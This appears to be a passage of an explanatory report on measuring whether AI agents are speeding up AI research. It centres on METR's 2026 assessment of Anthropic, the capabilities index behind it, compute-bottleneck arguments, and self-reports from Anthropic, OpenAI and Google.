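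Some of the savings require only patience and reasoning. Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to remove bugs before a run starts, stop runs as soon as the answer is clear, and analyse every result in depth. Hugging Face could have saved 37% of SmolLM3's compute if it had known every answer in advance. With perfect foresight, a company that used 90% of its compute for experiments could save up to that entire share, a tenfold gain.

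*You can't skip exploration* argues that reasoning can't give researchers perfect foresight. Even the world's best reasoner, with everyone else's general knowledge, would have to run experiments to learn details that nobody knows yet. The principles of good research carry over between fields, but a sense of which tests will be informative comes mostly from experience in one field, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. Models pick up some of this sense from written records, although they showed little of it when judging research proposals in the tests described earlier. Thousands of copies of a model, sharing every result, could gain experience much faster than a person can if there were enough experiments to learn from.

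Automated AI researchers can save compute on experiments only with approximations, such as small models and fitted trends, and these are least reliable for ideas whose benefits appear only at scale. Forethought mentions the extreme case of researchers who could, in principle, replace experiments completely by working through all of a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would save automated researchers no compute, because their thinking also runs on chips, and far less efficiently than the experiment would. *You can't skip exploration* allows in a footnote that a perfect simulation would also let researchers skip the real test. An engineer can simulate a bridge for much less than it costs to build one, but an exact simulation of a training run takes as much computing as the run itself.

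## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

The models in the previous section disagree about what happens when research labour grows much faster than computing power. AI companies have begun to find out, because their staff now hand much of their work to AI agents. The most detailed measurement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear goals.

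### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, which METR could place on the same timeline as public models because it knew when most employees had gained access to each one. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

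Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

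### How the index works

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, known as AECI. The index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its usual form, the share of a test that a model gets right is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and one three units better scores 95%. On a test three units harder, the first model would score only 5%.

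Every test is on the same scale, so a model doesn't have to be scored on all of them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method, says the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few tests connect the internal scores to the public ones, so the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Analysts look for a speed-up by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the second slope by the first. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) reports in *dprkay's Shortform* that the later line in METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year. With a ratio of 1.9, the earlier line rises by about 15 points a year.

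| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Analysts need this assumption to compare gains on hard tests with gains on easy ones. If they space the hard tests further apart in difficulty, recent models seem to have improved more. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

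METR suggests two reasons the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

The shape of the trend also matters, because recursive self-improvement would predict that progress keeps accelerating. Epoch AI has compared several curves for data of this kind, including an exponential, which would mean continued acceleration, and a line with one break, which would mean a single shift to a faster but steady pace. The two are hard to tell apart with only one year of noisy scores.

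### Tasks that a program can grade

An index of test scores can include only abilities that someone has managed to test. Most tests have a fixed goal and an answer that a program can check, and AI agents already do best under these conditions. Some agents from the same generation of models that was setting records on such tests rediscovered little of a known training method in InnovationEval, and reviewers rejected papers written by others. A model's index score could therefore rise quickly while its choice of research questions barely improved.

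Many of Anthropic's tests have also become too easy to show differences between the best models. Kinniment and colleagues report more generally that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A test on which every new model scores 98% gives almost no information about progress, so the latest part of the trend depends on the smaller number of tests that are still hard.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

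The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than AI agents. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Nobody credits the 2024 change to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much, and Anthropic may have obtained the same gain a year later. If agents had added a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

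This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already be part of their baseline. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI contributed a good deal to the speed-up in late 2025. METR still thinks AI is now responsible for most of the faster pace. Its reasons are among the material that Anthropic removed, and outsiders have no good way to choose between the two accounts.

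Part of the change may also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time gain from Anthropic's large Mythos model, but says the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay finds that a jump combined with a 1.63-fold increase in slope, which would still be a substantial speed-up, also matches the data quite well.

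### The missing evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The deleted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing the evidence would have let others argue about the conclusion, but might not have settled it.

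The missing material includes details that would help separate the three limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't see which bottlenecks METR considered, or how close any of them was to taking effect.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much can depend on unpublished numbers. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold that is reached when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of its report gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR thinks the mid-July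 models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes an early November securities filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thinks the company had already met it.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled research labour, and Cotra calculates by how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the deleted material.

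Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to contribute three times as much as they used to for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If methods used to supply two-thirds, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, speeding up the search by some factor through labour alone requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. Cotra uses a range of two to three for the speedup to allow for uncertainty, which gives four to nine times the labour. Because good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, Cotra settles on about ten times.

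Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls. Brinsa reports that in October they estimated, on average, that the company's best unreleased model sped up their personal work about twelvefold. METR gives these polls very little weight. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, it had already criticized the company for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. The similarity between the figures of 10 and 12 is therefore not strong evidence that either is right.

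Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's model, argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that progress has doubled even though labour has accelerated and the growth of compute has not. He concludes that this rules out the strongest versions of the claim that a shortage of experiments would cancel any gain from extra labour. For example, if labour and compute had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the pace at which a company finds better methods, and Cotra's calculation requires that pace to rise by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

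This conclusion depends on the higher estimates. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.4, AI caused 80% of the increase, and methods previously supplied half of all progress, then methods would have to improve only 1.64 times as fast. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, about four and a half times the labour would be enough. A strong compute bottleneck therefore fits easily with the low end of METR's range but is hard to reconcile with its central estimate.

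Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If a researcher who spent half their time coding began to code eight times faster, they would finish a project only 1.8 times faster, assuming the rest of the work took as long as before. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model made people four times as productive, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat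 lower.

Anthropic's tests show more directly where Claude helps. Each new model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week, and the agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

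Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 cases, the margin of error on each figure is eight or nine percentage points. Because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case, the test can show that models are improving but not that they choose better than people do. Anthropic still considers research taste a human strength.

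OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure counts the hours that agents run, not how much they achieve. It is therefore not equivalent to three extra researchers per person, since an agent that spends a day on a useless idea adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery. According to a remark that accompanied the figure, OpenAI's teams also use agents to fix infrastructure problems that once required specialist support. This is more relevant to know-how, because it means that at least some specialist knowledge no longer has to come from a colleague.

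By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research in October, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google credited the higher score to more compute and to investment in the organization.

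Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later ones, which is a much weaker meaning than self-improvement without people. AI could help in that sense without changing the overall trend, and the situation may also have changed after October. Frequent releases are poor evidence either way, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. The October report is better evidence on speed because it used a measured trend, while the interview gave no figure for the speed-up.

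Google and Anthropic both have AI write most of their code, but only Anthropic has found a clear acceleration. This difference is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about the whole field. Anthropic may use its agents better or have stronger ones, but nostalgebraist's explanation would also predict different dates for different companies.

### Disagreements about what comes next

Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck to full recursive self-improvement and thinks a simple extrapolation puts it less than a year away. He regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so this part of his case rests on METR's judgement. METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration within a year. That doesn't show that progress can keep accelerating until no people are needed, because a limit such as the supply of chips might matter only once AI is doing most of the work.

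Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI helps to build better AI, but friction prevents a runaway process. Anthropic's figures fit that description, since its staff feel 12 times faster but its models improve about twice as fast. But Cotra's calculation shows that an ordinary production function predicts a loss of this size, and the loss doesn't prevent acceleration if labour keeps growing fast enough. The dispute is about whether the losses grow faster than the gains, which a single year's ratio can't show.

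In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. Their argument is mainly about the wider world, where a hospital or a court may take years to change how it works, so it is compatible with fast progress inside AI companies. A milder version of the argument applies there too. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

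### Experienced staff and growing compute

Anthropic's agents worked for people who already knew how to train leading models. They chose the goals, noticed when a result looked wrong and decided what to scale up. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. If so, part of the apparent effect of AI came from adding skilled people, or from giving the agents better direction.

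The agents also had the company's code, tests and computers. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, when it would normally have taken two or three days. Claude could test each guess quickly on a system that other people had built, so it didn't need a veteran who remembered the option. It could not have tested guesses this quickly if the fault had appeared only after four days of training.

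METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the acceleration, but compute kept growing steadily throughout, and the acceleration could still have depended on that growth. As Davidson points out, some improvements may appear only at larger scales, so the same agents might have found far fewer improvements with a fixed supply of chips.

Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. This suggests that coding time had been limiting research, and that the company had enough compute for at least some additional small experiments. It doesn't show how many more the company could run before it ran out of compute.

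Companies could learn more by giving a new model to some research teams a few months before others, with the same compute for each, and comparing how much the teams' methods improved. To measure know-how, a company could give the same model and compute to a newly hired team that can't consult the existing staff or their records. A large difference in improvement between that team and an established one would mean the speed-up depends on what the company's people already know.
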